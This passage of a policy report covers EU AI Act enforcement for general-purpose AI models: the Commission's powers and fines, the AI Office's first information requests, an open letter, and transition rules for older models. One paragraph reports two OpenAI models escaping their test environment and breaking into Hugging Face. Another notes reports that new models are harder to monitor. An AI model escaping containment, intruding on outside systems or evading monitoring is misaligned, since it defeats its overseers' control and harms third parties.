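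The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

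The AI Office faced pressure to use these powers before it had them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, a member of Parliament who had criticised the final Code, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a corporate blog post". Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but in July the AI Office could not yet punish a provider for not doing so.

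The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them from the providers' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, but now it expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or had systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or complied in some other way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models.

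By November the questions had become more specific. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises press reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission had also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

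These are still requests for information, and no fine or forced withdrawal of a model was publicly known by early December 2026. There is also no confirmation that the Commission has designated any model as a systemic risk. But a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to that class even without designation, and Mätzler's account shows that the Office already treats some models as part of it.

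Several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the Commission to go further in an open letter that Uuk describes, calling for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for compute. If a provider underestimates its compute and reports nothing, the AI Office may not learn that the safety duties apply.

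Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain these models if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps in what they know about the training data.

This transition also covers some new releases, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, however much it changes later. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test does not apply to the original provider. A version released in 2026 under a new name can therefore count as an old model and have until 2027 to comply. The Commission chose this reading for legal certainty, because it has not yet found a good way to separate minor updates from new models. It also acknowledges that telling them apart may require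 technical details that providers do not publish, so outsiders often cannot know whether a new release has to comply now or in 2027.
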